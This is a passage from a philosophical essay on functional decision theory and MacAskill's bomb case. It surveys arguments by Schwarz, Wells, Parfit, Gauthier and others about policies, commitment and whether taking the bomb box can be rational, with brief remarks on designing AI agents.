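An exchange under MacAskill's essay in 2019 shows how far the defenders themselves will go. A commenter sympathetic to UDT considered an agent who can't tell whether she is real or simulated and who is selfish in an "indexical" way, meaning that she cares only about what happens to *her*, and not to any copy. She sees the bomb and reasons that if she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter, since she will cease to exist as soon as she makes it. If she is real, Left will burn her. So she should take Right. The commenter thought that this version of MacAskill's argument works, at least for human beings. UDT ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", so it in effect forces the agent to care about her copies. (The commenter saw no problem in this for AI systems, which nobody needs to build with selfish values.)

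Another participant correctly replied that even this selfish agent would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. She has a 50% chance of being real, and if she is, her copy has made the same commitment. With D at $10 million, binding herself to Left would cost her about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ dollars in expectation, compared with about $50 for Right. The participant concluded that taking Right is just what happens when someone fails to make a beneficial commitment.

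The first commenter agreed, but said the agent could reply that she had made no commitment and that, given her values, taking Right is now rational. The commenter didn't know how to answer her without showing that her values are somehow wrong. The other participant accepted that Right would be rational for her.

The concession may be broader than it appears. If the predictor studied the agent's brain without simulating her, she has no copy and can be sure that she is real. UDT still recommends Left, because it counts the histories in which there was never a bomb. To justify Right, she would have to be indifferent to the people she might have been, as well as to any copies of her, which means she is already judging her choice after the observation.

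The participant then suggested that the selfish agent could adopt UDT when she sees the bomb, counting only copies of herself who had made no commitment and had also seen a bomb. The participant thought UDT would then recommend Right. The first commenter saw nothing wrong with the reasoning, but doubted that the agent would still be selfish in the original sense, or that a human could make such a commitment binding. On this proposal, two agents who both follow UDT and face the same bomb could take different boxes, because one adopted the theory before looking and the other after.

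## What is the argument for judging the choice after the bomb is seen?

Critics of FDT compare only the agents who see a bomb, among whom those who take Right do better. Across all runs, agents who take Right do worse, so the critics need a reason to count only the agents who see a bomb.

The argument comes from Schwarz's 2018 review of the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. In his blackmail example, FDT recommends that the victim not pay the $1, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who refuse. Schwarz answers that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The threat has already arrived, and the victim can choose only between paying and ruin. Similarly, the bomb agent can't choose an empty Left box. Those who took Left and found it empty were luckier than she is, and she can no longer get their outcome.

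A LessWrong user called dxu replied that a story about blackmail might describe a real victim, or only a hypothetical one whose reaction the blackmailer is considering. On this view, the victim's decision settles which she is, and someone who refuses to pay is very probably hypothetical. Schwarz answered in 2020 that he is sure he is real, and sure that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. His answer fits the bomb case well, because MacAskill's error rate allows real people to see a bomb, take Left and die.

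### What "utility achieved" can mean

Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important test of a decision theory is how much utility it achieves. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill agrees with the spirit of this test but finds that they apply it in six different ways, which don't all favour the same box.

| Measure of utility | Better choice at the bomb |
|---|---|
| What an agent gets over her lifetime | Left if one reckons from before the prediction, Right if one reckons from the sight of the bomb |
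| Her average over repeated trials | Left if each trial starts with a new prediction, Right if each starts with a bomb in view |
| What she can expect | Left before she looks, Right afterwards |
| What a theory tends to achieve in practice | No clear answer, since nobody has met such a predictor |
| Results in "fair" problems | Left, if the bomb's presence counts as depending on her behaviour |
| Utility in worlds other than the one she observes | Left |

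MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which theory would bring an agent the most utility if she followed it all her life. In the bomb case, the answer depends entirely on how we compare the outcomes at the boxes, because he stipulates that she will never meet another predictor and so the two policies differ over her lifetime only in what happens there.

The average result of facing the dilemma repeatedly depends on whether the dilemma includes the prediction. If it does, someone who faced the predictor every day for 80 years and always took Left would save about $2.9 million, with a total risk of death of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. If each trial instead began with a bomb already in Left, she would die on the first day, while someone who always took Right would go on paying $100 a day. Demski's rule that a problem must come with a construction would settle this in favour of Left, but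 the critics don't accept that rule as a standard for judging acts.

MacAskill points out that in practice he doesn't run CDT, EDT or FDT, and that his brain couldn't handle the calculations. He mostly follows rules of thumb, and a good set of these would surely include avoiding live bombs.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to discussing the bomb case when they describe an FDT agent who considers worlds in which she would have seen something else. They accept that she may end up "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations". MacAskill doesn't find it compelling to judge agents by how they do across such worlds, and he adds that CDT and EDT could also do well by that criterion, depending on which worlds count. For example, if only worlds with a bomb in Left count, agents who take Right do best.

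MacAskill overstates his case, however, when he claims that FDT does very poorly on any precise version of "utility achieved". Average utility over trials that each include a new prediction is a precise measure, and left-takers do better on it. Demski was puzzled that MacAskill could see no sensible perspective from which FDT achieves more.

### Does every theory win by its own measure?

The more serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares assume what they set out to prove. They say that FDT gets more utility than its rivals in the classic problems. But a follower of CDT thinks that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem has the higher expected utility, and MacAskill notes that the dispute is about how to calculate expected utility. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that CDT gets the most utility when utility is calculated causally, and EDT when it is calculated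 evidentially, so FDT's success when it is calculated from what follows from one's decision algorithm is no evidence in its favour.

Schwarz points out that whether a problem counts as "fair" depends on what one means by dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. In the bomb case, likewise, a follower of CDT will say that the outcome depends on a box filled long ago, and only someone who already accepts FDT's account of dependence will call the case fair.

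The critics' measure is open to the same charge. When they count only the agents who see a bomb, they treat the bomb as a fixed fact that the agent must respond to, but under FDT it is not fixed in the relevant way. One commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* thought that applying Guaranteed Payoffs is little more than judging FDT by CDT. That is slightly unfair, since EDT also satisfies the principle, even though it disagrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem. But CDT and EDT agree in the bomb case because both have the agent condition on what she has seen, and the dispute is about whether she should.

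In January 2019 Schwarz proposed judging decision theories by which gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thought this was a better test than average success across a population, though he said he couldn't prove it was more adequate. CDT generally wins on this test if the agents are selfish. The phrase "however those problems came about" matters most, because it excludes the predictor's response to the agent, which is FDT's whole reason for taking Left.

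Some claims about who does better are still meaningful. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that EDT often leaves its followers best off on average, and gives the smoking lesion problem as an example. Smoking is harmless in this problem, but a lesion causes both ill health and a tendency to smoke. EDT tells people not to smoke, since smoking is a sign of the lesion. The essay concludes that EDT's followers will have better health, which seems wrong. If a fifth of the population has the lesion, about a fifth of EDT's followers will have it too, unless the lesion also affects which decision theory people believe. They will be as ill as everyone else and will have missed the pleasure of smoking. MacAskill remarked that he would want a daughter who might carry a cancer gene to follow EDT, and a commenter under his essay made a similar point, that her decision theory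 can't change whether she was born with the gene.

How well a theory's followers do is a factual matter, and the facts sometimes refute a claim made for the theory. In the bomb case, both sides agree on these facts. They disagree about whether the wealth of Left-takers as a group is evidence that taking Left is rational.

Demski grants that CDT and EDT are each optimal by their own standards, but denies that they and FDT are in symmetric positions. If agents could choose which theory to apply to later problems, those following CDT or EDT would in many cases choose FDT, while those following FDT would keep it. This is a real difference, but it concerns a choice made in advance, which an agent who has read the note can no longer make.

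### The question "Why ain'cha rich?"

For decades before anyone proposed FDT, philosophers argued about whether riches are a sign of rationality. In Newcomb's problem, people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" *Riches and Rationality* describes a conversation in which Chloe, who took both boxes, tells Erica, who took one, that taking both would have made her $1,000 richer whatever the forecast was. Erica replies with the same question.

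The standard answer comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), which argues that if a very good predictor of behaviour rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. A critic of FDT can say the same about the bomb. The predictor gives a free box to anyone who would burn herself to death to save $100, so such people unsurprisingly save money.

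Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), asked whether people who take one box also have to accept this moral. He took both boxes himself and would have liked the answer to be yes. To find out, he imagined that the predictor changes sides and leaves the million only when he forecasts the choice that EDT calls irrational. There are three possibilities:

- If EDT calls taking one box irrational, one-boxers get the million. Taking one box is then the better news, so EDT recommends it.
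- If EDT calls taking both boxes irrational, two-boxers get the million, so EDT recommends taking both.
- If EDT ranks the choices equally, the predictor never leaves a million. Taking both is then better by $1,000, so the choices are not equal.

Each possibility is self-contradictory, so no such predictor can exist. A follower of EDT who knows that one choice will bring riches has a reason to make it. She can therefore consistently deny that the predictor rewards irrationality, and Lewis concluded that the dispute was "a standoff".

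Lewis's result protects EDT as long as the agent doesn't know what the predictor has done. In the bomb case she does know, so EDT recommends Right, and its followers almost always end up $100 poorer than people who take Left. They need Gibbard and Harper's moral as much as followers of CDT do. The result still protects FDT, because FDT gives the same verdict whether the boxes are open or closed. If a predictor simulated the agent at the bomb and rewarded whichever output was irrational by FDT's standard, the reward would make that output rational by the same standard, and the same contradiction would follow. The old dispute between EDT and CDT thus becomes one between FDT and both of them.

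In 2008 Arntzenius argued against EDT with his baseball bets, in which people who follow EDT do worse on average than people who follow CDT. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT, objected in 2012 that his example was subtly incoherent and that he had averaged over an inappropriate population of bets. The second objection also applies to the bomb case. People who back the Red Sox do $1 better than people who back the Yankees and hear the same announcement. They do worse overall only because they hear the bad announcement more often. Similarly, a Right-taker does better than a Left-taker if there is a bomb, does equally well if there is none, and does worse overall because she nearly always finds a bomb.

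A follower of EDT can ask "Why ain'cha rich?" in Newcomb's problem and still reject Arntzenius's use of it if she holds that one should average over people who know what the agent knows when she chooses. In Newcomb's problem nobody has seen inside the opaque box, so everybody counts. In the baseball case, only people who heard the same announcement count, and in the bomb case only people who have seen a bomb. This principle gives the critics' comparison a more general basis, but a defender of FDT will reject it because it requires the agent to condition on what she has seen.

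### Equal opportunities

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells gives a different reason to doubt that the Left-takers' wealth shows they chose well. He imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is richer because he had better opportunities, not because he made better decisions. He gives up $1,000 a month by leaving the other box, while Green could not have done better than he did.

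According to Wells, the same is true of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor scans the agent's brain for some property that people who take one box tend to have. People with the property get the chance to win a million, and people without it don't. We can judge who chose rationally by comparing the two groups' wealth only if they had equal opportunities, as they do when a coin toss decides what is in the box.

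Wells also considers a version in which the agent can look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee not to look. If the predictor is 90% reliable, an EDT agent will pay up to $799,000 not to look, because she knows that she would take both boxes after looking and that this would be a sign that the box is empty. Wells contrasts her with an "insane theorist", who looks and then takes one box anyway. This theorist ends up richer, because the predictor usually leaves the million for both agents and only the EDT agent pays the fee. Wells draws no conclusion about who chose rationally, since the predictor puts anyone who takes both boxes at a disadvantage. FDT gives the same advice as the insane theorist when the predictor models the agent's choice, so the same reply applies when FDT's followers end up richer.

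By this standard, the wealth of Left-takers is not evidence about whether taking Left is rational, because they almost always find an empty box and Right-takers almost never do. If we equalise opportunities by comparing only people who see a bomb, the Right-takers do better.

Two features of Wells's argument weaken its force against FDT. First, the observer in his example rewards blue eyes regardless of what anyone would choose, and Green would still have green eyes if he started taking one box, so FDT agrees that both agents should take both boxes. In the bomb case, however, the predictor fills the box according to what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, so her opportunities depend on the choice we are assessing. Second, when Wells says that an agent's circumstances are outside her control, he means that they don't depend causally on her present acts. Someone who thinks that a simulated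 choice also depends on her in the relevant way will not agree that her opportunities were outside her control.

His own replacement argument counts against EDT but not against FDT. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or, for no benefit, buy it for $3,000. A predictor has forecast which she will do. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the check and the forecast was that she would take it for free, and turns it off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast was that she would buy it. Otherwise, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. She can look at the light or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

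If the predictor is perfect and the light is on, an agent who buys the box can be certain that it holds the check, and she ends up $3,000 ahead. If she takes it for free, there is a one-third chance that it holds the invoice, and she gains about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, buying the box loses about $3,667 on average and taking it for free loses $4,000. An EDT agent would therefore buy the box whatever she saw, and would lose $2,000 on average. Foreseeing this, she pays the $2,000 fee not to see the light, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

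An FDT agent does what the CDT agent does, because no policy of hers could affect the coin, so any policy of buying wastes $3,000. When opportunities are equal in Wells's sense, judging by the best policy therefore gives the result he wants. His condition removes the defenders' evidence for Left, but it doesn't show FDT making a mistake in a case that both sides would accept as a test.

### Does the comparison pick out a freak accident?

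Defenders of Left object that the critics judge FDT only by the one run in a trillion trillion in which it fails. Vaniver, for example, complained that MacAskill ignores the other 999,999,999,999,999,999,999,999 runs, in which FDT saves $100. Looking only at agents who see a bomb also skews the comparison, because Right-takers ordinarily see one, while Left-takers see one only when the predictor errs.

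Comparisons of this sort can mislead. A vaccine that keeps nearly everyone out of hospital may look useless if one compares only hospital patients, because the vaccinated patients there are the few for whom it failed. A health ministry deciding whether to buy the vaccine should count everyone, but a doctor choosing a treatment should ask only what helps patients who are already ill. The critics think the bomb agent is in the doctor's position. The defenders answer, as they did about the crashed plane, that the agent's own policy affected her chance of facing the bomb.

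The critics can also avoid the objection by changing the example. In an example from *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each agent to forecast whether she would painfully cut off her own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. He wakes her only if he forecasts that she would. His forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and waking up is very good for her. If she is woken, FDT tells her to cut off the leg thirty years later.

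Suppose waking is worth ten times as much as a leg, and the predictor is right 999 times in 1,000 about both kinds of agent. Out of 1,000 people who would cut, 999 wake up and lose a leg. Out of 1,000 who would refuse, one wakes up and keeps both legs. Measured in legs, the expected value of being a cutter is 0.999 × (10 − 1), or about 9, and that of being a refuser is 0.001 × 10, or 0.01. Cutting is the better policy unless a leg is worth more than about 99.9% of the value of waking.

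Here nearly every cutter faces the awful choice, so nobody can complain that the example selects a rare failure of the predictor. Yet cutting off the leg seems about as senseless as taking the bomb, because the agent has been awake for thirty years and the chance that she is awake is already 100%.

Schwarz gives a similar example. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably never have been born, so it recommends having the child. Schwarz concludes that FDT followers have much worse lives in this case than CDT followers. A commenter objected that the comparison is unfair because the CDT follower chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the FDT follower chooses between a bad life and none.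 Which group does better again depends on whom one counts. Among men who exist, the childless ones are happier, but having the child may be the better policy if one also counts those who would never have been born.

A defender of FDT can compare the leg to the hitchhiker's $1,000, because in both cases the agent gives something up after receiving a benefit that she got only because she would give it up. But the hitchhiker's money goes to the man who rescued her, and many people would pay him out of gratitude or because they had promised. Nobody receives anything when the agent cuts off her leg, so the case tests the policy argument without those motives. The case is also harder for a critic who relies on Gauthier's rule. That rule allowed the critic to pay the driver and still take Right at the bomb, because the Left-taker's policy had left her worse off. The cutter's policy has given her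 thirty years of waking life, so the rule requires her to cut as long as those years are worth more to her than the leg.

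## Can the best policy require an irrational act?

A critic can accept that taking Left is the better policy ex ante and still say that the Left-taker acts irrationally when she takes the bomb. On this view, it is good to be someone who takes Left, because such people almost always find the box empty, but the rare one who sees a bomb makes a fatal mistake by sticking to her policy. The critic can therefore keep Guaranteed Payoffs. Most defenders of FDT reject this compromise because they think carrying out the best policy can't be a mistake.

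### Judging the agent and judging the act

MacAskill proposes a version of the compromise in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He notes that we can evaluate characters, motives, dispositions and sets of rules as well as acts. A theory can evaluate something directly, by its own consequences, or indirectly, by its relation to something else. For example, the philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism evaluates sets of rules by their consequences, but acts by whether they conform to the best set. On Hooker's view, an act can therefore be right even if another act would have done more good.

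MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A chess player wins by checkmating the other player's king, but she will play badly if she thinks only about that. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian who calculates the effects of everything she does may seem to be using people, and so do less good than someone who tries to be kind and almost never lies.

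MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly looking for the best decision procedure, and then count an act as rational if it conforms to that procedure. CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness that evaluate acts directly, so he finds it odd to treat FDT as their rival. On this reading, someone who takes Left may follow an excellent procedure and still do the wrong thing, as a chess player can lose from a winning position by following a good rule of thumb.

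MacAskill's alternative is a "global" theory, which judges everything, including acts and dispositions, by whether it maximizes expected utility. Global CDT calculates expected utility from causal effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to global CDT, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because other people can read her character. In that case, cooperating is irrational, but the disposition that produces it is rational. MacAskill doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

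In the bomb case, however, global CDT's judgment of the disposition changes over time, just as CDT's advice about binding oneself does. A disposition to take Left is the best one to have before the prediction and a terrible one to have once the bomb is in the box. MacAskill's compromise therefore requires judging the disposition before the prediction but the act after the bomb is in place.

In recent work on self-control, *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou similarly suggests that acts and deliberative procedures won't receive conflicting verdicts if we evaluate both as wholes or both through time. Her examples include people who fail at a long project by neglecting it a little at a time. In such cases, what someone is doing at one moment depends on what she does over a longer period. The bomb agent's choice is harder to treat as part of a longer activity, because the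 policy's benefit comes through a simulation that may have ended before she was born.

### A disposition that turns deadly

Gauthier, unlike MacAskill, argued that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in the agent's interest to have. Trustworthy people can make agreements that others would refuse to make with a cheat, so they benefit from being trustworthy. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would bring a greater benefit. He assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that they can't reliably hide their intentions.

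Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers with an example that closely resembles the bomb case. A man and a woman live on a desert island and can see through each other's pretences. He keeps threatening to explode a bomb to enslave her. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so that threatening her is pointless, and she does. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational for her to acquire the disposition but would be irrational to act on it now and die.

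His lapse corresponds to the predictor's error. Gauthier at first accepted that she should ignore the threat, but he later changed his view to avoid this result. Parfit thinks Gauthier would have to change it again. The table applies the three versions to Parfit's example, the bomb case and Parfit's hitchhiker, assuming that each disposition covers only the situation in question.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if | Threat over the coconut | Bomb in Left | Hitchhiker, safe in town |
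|---|---|---|---|
| the agent had good reason to acquire it | Ignore it | Left | Pay |
| she still has reason to think that acquiring it made her life go better | Give in | Right | Pay |
| she has reason to think that having it now makes her life go better | Give in | Right | Refuse |

The second row is close to the rule that allowed a critic to pay the driver and still take Right. Parfit objects that the threat-ignorer's disposition may have saved her life some years ago. If so, it has made her life go better overall, even though it is about to kill her, and the rule requires her to die rather than give up the coconut.

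The same difficulty arises at the boxes. Suppose the agent was once the hitchhiker, and the driver rescued her because she always follows the best policy. That disposition saved her life, so under Gauthier's second version she should act on it now and take Left, despite the bomb. But if she has two separate dispositions, one to pay drivers and one to take Left, only the second has harmed her, and she should take Right. A critic who relies on this rule has to explain how finely to divide an agent's dispositions, and Gauthier's principle doesn't settle that.

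The third version avoids the problem but gives up most of what Gauthier wanted. A hitchhiker who is already safe and will never need another lift gains nothing more from being trustworthy. In general, people could rationally break any promise they could break secretly and quickly.

Another of Parfit's examples works against Gauthier but not against FDT. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was sensible, but burning the manuscripts does nothing to protect anyone. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a useful disposition, then burning the manuscripts is rational, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

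An FDT agent can agree with Parfit here. The robber responds to the drug, not to what the man would do with his manuscripts, so a policy of sparing them would have protected the children equally well. The coconut case is harder for FDT, since the threatener usually refrains because of how the target would respond to a threat.

### Drinking the toxin

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would receive the money hours before she is due to drink and could keep it without drinking. She may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out. By the afternoon, drinking would only make her ill. She can foresee this at midnight, so she will find it difficult to form the intention.

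The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a survey that Andreou revised in 2025, explains why Gauthier and the philosopher Edward McClennen think she should drink. On their view, a rational agent follows the deliberative procedure that best serves her concerns, which isn't always to choose the act that best serves them. Someone who always chooses the best act can't form the intention to drink, so she doesn't get the million. A "resolute" agent, who carries out a plan she did well to adopt, gets the million and is ill for a day. The survey notes that philosophers do not widely accept this conclusion and that some find it completely counterintuitive.

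In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy denies that if it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, it is also rational to drink it. He argues that two arguments for this inference fail, one that treats the intention as a promise to oneself and one from Gauthier that appeals to self-interest. If he is right, the million is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink.

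Resolute choice seems to favour Left if the agent planned, before looking, to take it. The plan was worth adopting because it was almost certain to save her $100, and a resolute agent doesn't drop a plan just because she would now prefer something else. But if she never made a plan, resolute choice doesn't apply. On Gauthier's later view, the toxin drinker should carry out her plan because she is better off for having adopted it, even counting the illness, but the agent who sees a bomb in Left should not, because taking it would leave her much worse off.

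Resoluteness also requires more at the boxes than in Kavka's puzzle. Suppose the billionaire's device for reading intentions can fail, and a woman who intended to drink the toxin finds no money in her account. She could have planned to drink only if the money arrived. She would still have been confident of drinking, and if the billionaire accepts that plan as an intention to drink, the exception would not have hurt her chance of getting the money. Someone committed to taking Left cannot make a similar exception for when Left contains a bomb, because the predictor decides whether to put it there by checking what she would do in that case.

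Sticking to a plan is easiest to defend when the person following it benefits. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined someone attached to a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently move down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers one more step, and he ends up in agony. Andreou reports wide agreement that he should resist the temptation to keep going.

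Michael Bratman, who also defends sticking to plans, suggests an explanation. In his view, a planner should consider how she will see matters when the plan is complete, and should normally avoid changes she will later regret. The man with the device will be glad he stopped early, but the woman who takes the bomb will regret it, so Bratman's test appears to favour Right.

### Is the Left-taker worshipping a rule?

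Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about rule utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it conforms to the rules that would do the most good if people generally followed them. In 1956, J. J. C. Smart imagined a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. It is a useful rule of thumb for someone who has no time to calculate or doesn't trust her own judgment. But Smart thought it would be "rule worship" to obey the rule when she knows that breaking it would be better. A critic can say the same of the Left-taker, who knows she is in the one run in a trillion trillion in which her policy fails.

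Smart's charge fits the bomb agent less well than it seems to. A rule utilitarian can avoid it by writing exceptions into her rule, but if she adds every beneficial exception, the rule recommends whatever act does the most good, and her theory no longer differs from act utilitarianism. The bomb agent can't improve her policy in this way, because adding the exception "unless there is a bomb in Left" would turn it into the Right-taker's policy, which is no better.

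The critic can still ask why an agent who is already facing the exception should obey the rule. A rule utilitarian may answer that other people rely on the rule or that it is unfair to make an exception for oneself, but the agent in this case is the last person in the universe and can't appeal to either reason.

### Does it matter that FDT endorses itself?

Demski accepts that one can evaluate acts, policies and procedures separately, but he thinks that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should prescribe the best acts. He argues that CDT and EDT fail this test because their followers would often switch to FDT for later problems, while FDT's followers would keep it. A CDT agent who expects the bomb predictor to simulate her next week would pay almost $100 to switch.

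Gauthier once defended his own theory in a similar way. He began with the standard view that an act is rational if it is likely to be best for the agent, and argued that on this view people should believe his theory, because believing it would be better for them. Parfit reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the standard view is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard view is false, it doesn't matter what people should believe according to it. Either way, the standard view doesn't support Gauthier's theory.

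The objection also applies to anyone who argues for FDT on the grounds that CDT recommends adopting it. If CDT is right about acts, FDT is wrong about the bomb, however much money its followers save. If CDT is wrong about acts, its recommendation is no evidence for FDT. Demski can reply that he is proposing a consistency condition, not relying on CDT's authority. The condition is that a correct theory of rational choice should not advise its followers to abandon it, and CDT doesn't meet it.

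It is unclear why a theory of rational acts should have to be one that agents benefit from holding. Parfit distinguishes reasons to think a belief is true from reasons to want to hold it, and saving $100 is only a reason to want the belief. CDT treats adopting a theory as an act with causal effects, so a CDT agent who pays to become an FDT agent is following CDT correctly. She can consistently expect her future self to act irrationally and be glad of it, just as the man who takes the drug is glad that it will make him mad.

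The fact that a theory endorses itself is also only weak support for it. The rule "always take the left-hand box, and never adopt another rule" endorses itself, but it is foolish. FDT also doesn't always endorse itself. MacAskill imagines a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, and an FDT agent there would convert to another theory if it could do so in time. Defenders exclude such cases as unfair, but then FDT endorses itself only on the problems where they already think it does best.

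It also matters when the agent chooses her theory, because a CDT agent sees no benefit in switching after the prediction. Suppose an agent facing the bomb can take a pill that changes which theory she follows. CDT and EDT agents would refuse a pill that made them follow FDT, because they would then take the bomb box and die. An FDT agent would refuse a pill that made her follow CDT, because she thinks the predictor would have foreseen that she would take it and then choose Right. So at that point, agents of all three kinds would keep their own theory.

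Demski's second argument uses MacAskill's own global theory, on which we can evaluate anything, including the output of the agent's algorithm for the input "a bomb in Left". An intervention that made this output Left would also change the simulation's output, so Left is the best output according to global CDT. Global EDT gives the same result, because learning that an agent's algorithm outputs Left for this input is good news about her prospects in bomb cases.

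This is awkward for MacAskill, because the agent can't take Right while her algorithm outputs Left. His theory seems to give two verdicts on a single choice. He can answer that she is deciding how to act, and that the act occurs only at the boxes, while the output also occurs in the simulation. A programmer could change the output in both places by rewriting the algorithm before either run. But the agent at the boxes is one of the runs, and on a causal view she affects only what happens there.

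One commenter under MacAskill's essay defined FDT as the view that the right act in any problem is what an agent would do if it were built as CDT recommends. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a follower of CDT should build an agent that takes only the opaque box, since the way she builds it will cause both its choice and the predictor's forecast. Critics can accept all of CDT's advice to the builder and still deny that it determines what the agent should do.

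People who design AI systems are in the builder's position, and both sides treat what to build as a separate question. MacAskill expects the best procedure to code into an AI to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on facts about the world and the system's computing resources. Vaniver expects that people will be able to put AIs in situations like Newcomb's problem, and another commenter argues that a robot programmed with CDT would rewrite itself if it could. Even a designer who accepts CDT should build an agent that takes Left if she expects someone to simulate its program as accurately as the bomb predictor does. But she chooses before the prediction, so a critic can agree with her design and still think taking the bomb is irrational.

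### A separate theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (Schmied, July 2026) proposes that the two sides divide the subject. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational". Someone who has made the "great commitment" does what FDT recommends, but Schmied doesn't have to claim that burning to death is rational. The proposal's only claim about what people ought to do is that they should make the commitment as early as possible.

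This is close to MacAskill's compromise, but Schmied thinks global CDT handles some cases badly. Suppose the predictor in a counterfactual mugging uses a fixed mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. He asks the agent for money because the digit is even. Once she knows the digit, no possible world remains in which it is odd, so global CDT gives no weight to the payment she would have received if it were odd, even when it evaluates dispositions. A committed agent asks what she would have agreed to before she knew the digit, and pays. Meacham's cohesive rule makes much the same recommendations as commitment theory, but Schmied objects that it calls taking the bomb rational.

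A commenter objected that the proposal gives up on defending the word "rational", which the commenter thought mattered more than making FDT's advice easier to accept. The commenter hoped for an account on which people should always do what is rational, and didn't want to concede that people should sometimes force themselves to be irrational until such an account had been ruled out. Schmied replied that the proposal was mainly a way to start a conversation, and that one could instead say that rationality has two facets, one of which decision theorists had overlooked. The commenter worried that this would win a few converts but spread conceptual confusion.

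Schmied doesn't fully accept the proposal either. In a footnote, Schmied calls it a framing that ultimately fails, because nobody can justify choosing Left as the option that maximizes utility without taking a position on metaphysical questions, such as whether possible people who never existed should count.

The proposal is more plausible as a description of how someone could take the bomb than as a reason to take it. Robert Nozick argued that an act can have "symbolic utility", or value that comes from what the act stands for. Acting out of loyalty to his past self might have this kind of value for Schmied's narrator. If he values that loyalty more than the rest of his life, taking Left gives him the most utility and CDT recommends it too, so the theories no longer disagree about the case. If he values it less, his commitment explains why he burns to death but does not make Left a good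 choice.

Another commenter argued that an agent should take Right because she can't be sure which decision theory is correct. Suppose she weighs the stakes under each theory. If FDT is right, being someone who takes Right costs her about $100. If CDT is right, taking the bomb costs her D. With D at $10 million, she should take Left only if she is more than 99.999% sure of FDT. The predictor will predict this and plant the bomb, so she will almost always pay $100, but she may think that a reasonable price for insurance against being wrong about decision theory. This hedge assumes she can compare the two theories' stakes on a single scale, which philosophers dispute.

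### The bomb as extortion

Also in July 2026, the decision theorist who argued that only a counterfactual predictor can leave an informative note suggested a different way to make the Left-taker's death seem less strange. In his modified version of FDT, an agent starts from the act that CDT recommends, then looks for processes that she has good evidence will match her own decisions, such as a simulation of her. She departs from CDT only if she can gain by using the match, after allowing for the chance that it isn't real. This version avoids reasoning from impossible suppositions, and it still recommends Left in the bomb case if the agent is sure enough of the simulation.

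He compares the predictor to a criminal who can encrypt a company's data and demand a ransom. The criminal predicts whether the company would pay, and attacks only if it would, because attacking a company that refuses wastes effort and may attract the police. Paying the ransom corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left with the bomb inside. A company that always refuses will occasionally lose its data because the criminal misjudges it. He regards that loss, and the Left-taker's death, as an accepted downside of a policy that does well in nearly every other case.

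As with the bomb, refusing is the better policy only if the forecasts are reliable enough for the stakes. If the ransom is $1 million and losing the data would cost $10 million, refusing is better only if the criminal's forecasts are wrong less than one time in 11, the same threshold as for the $1,000 fine.

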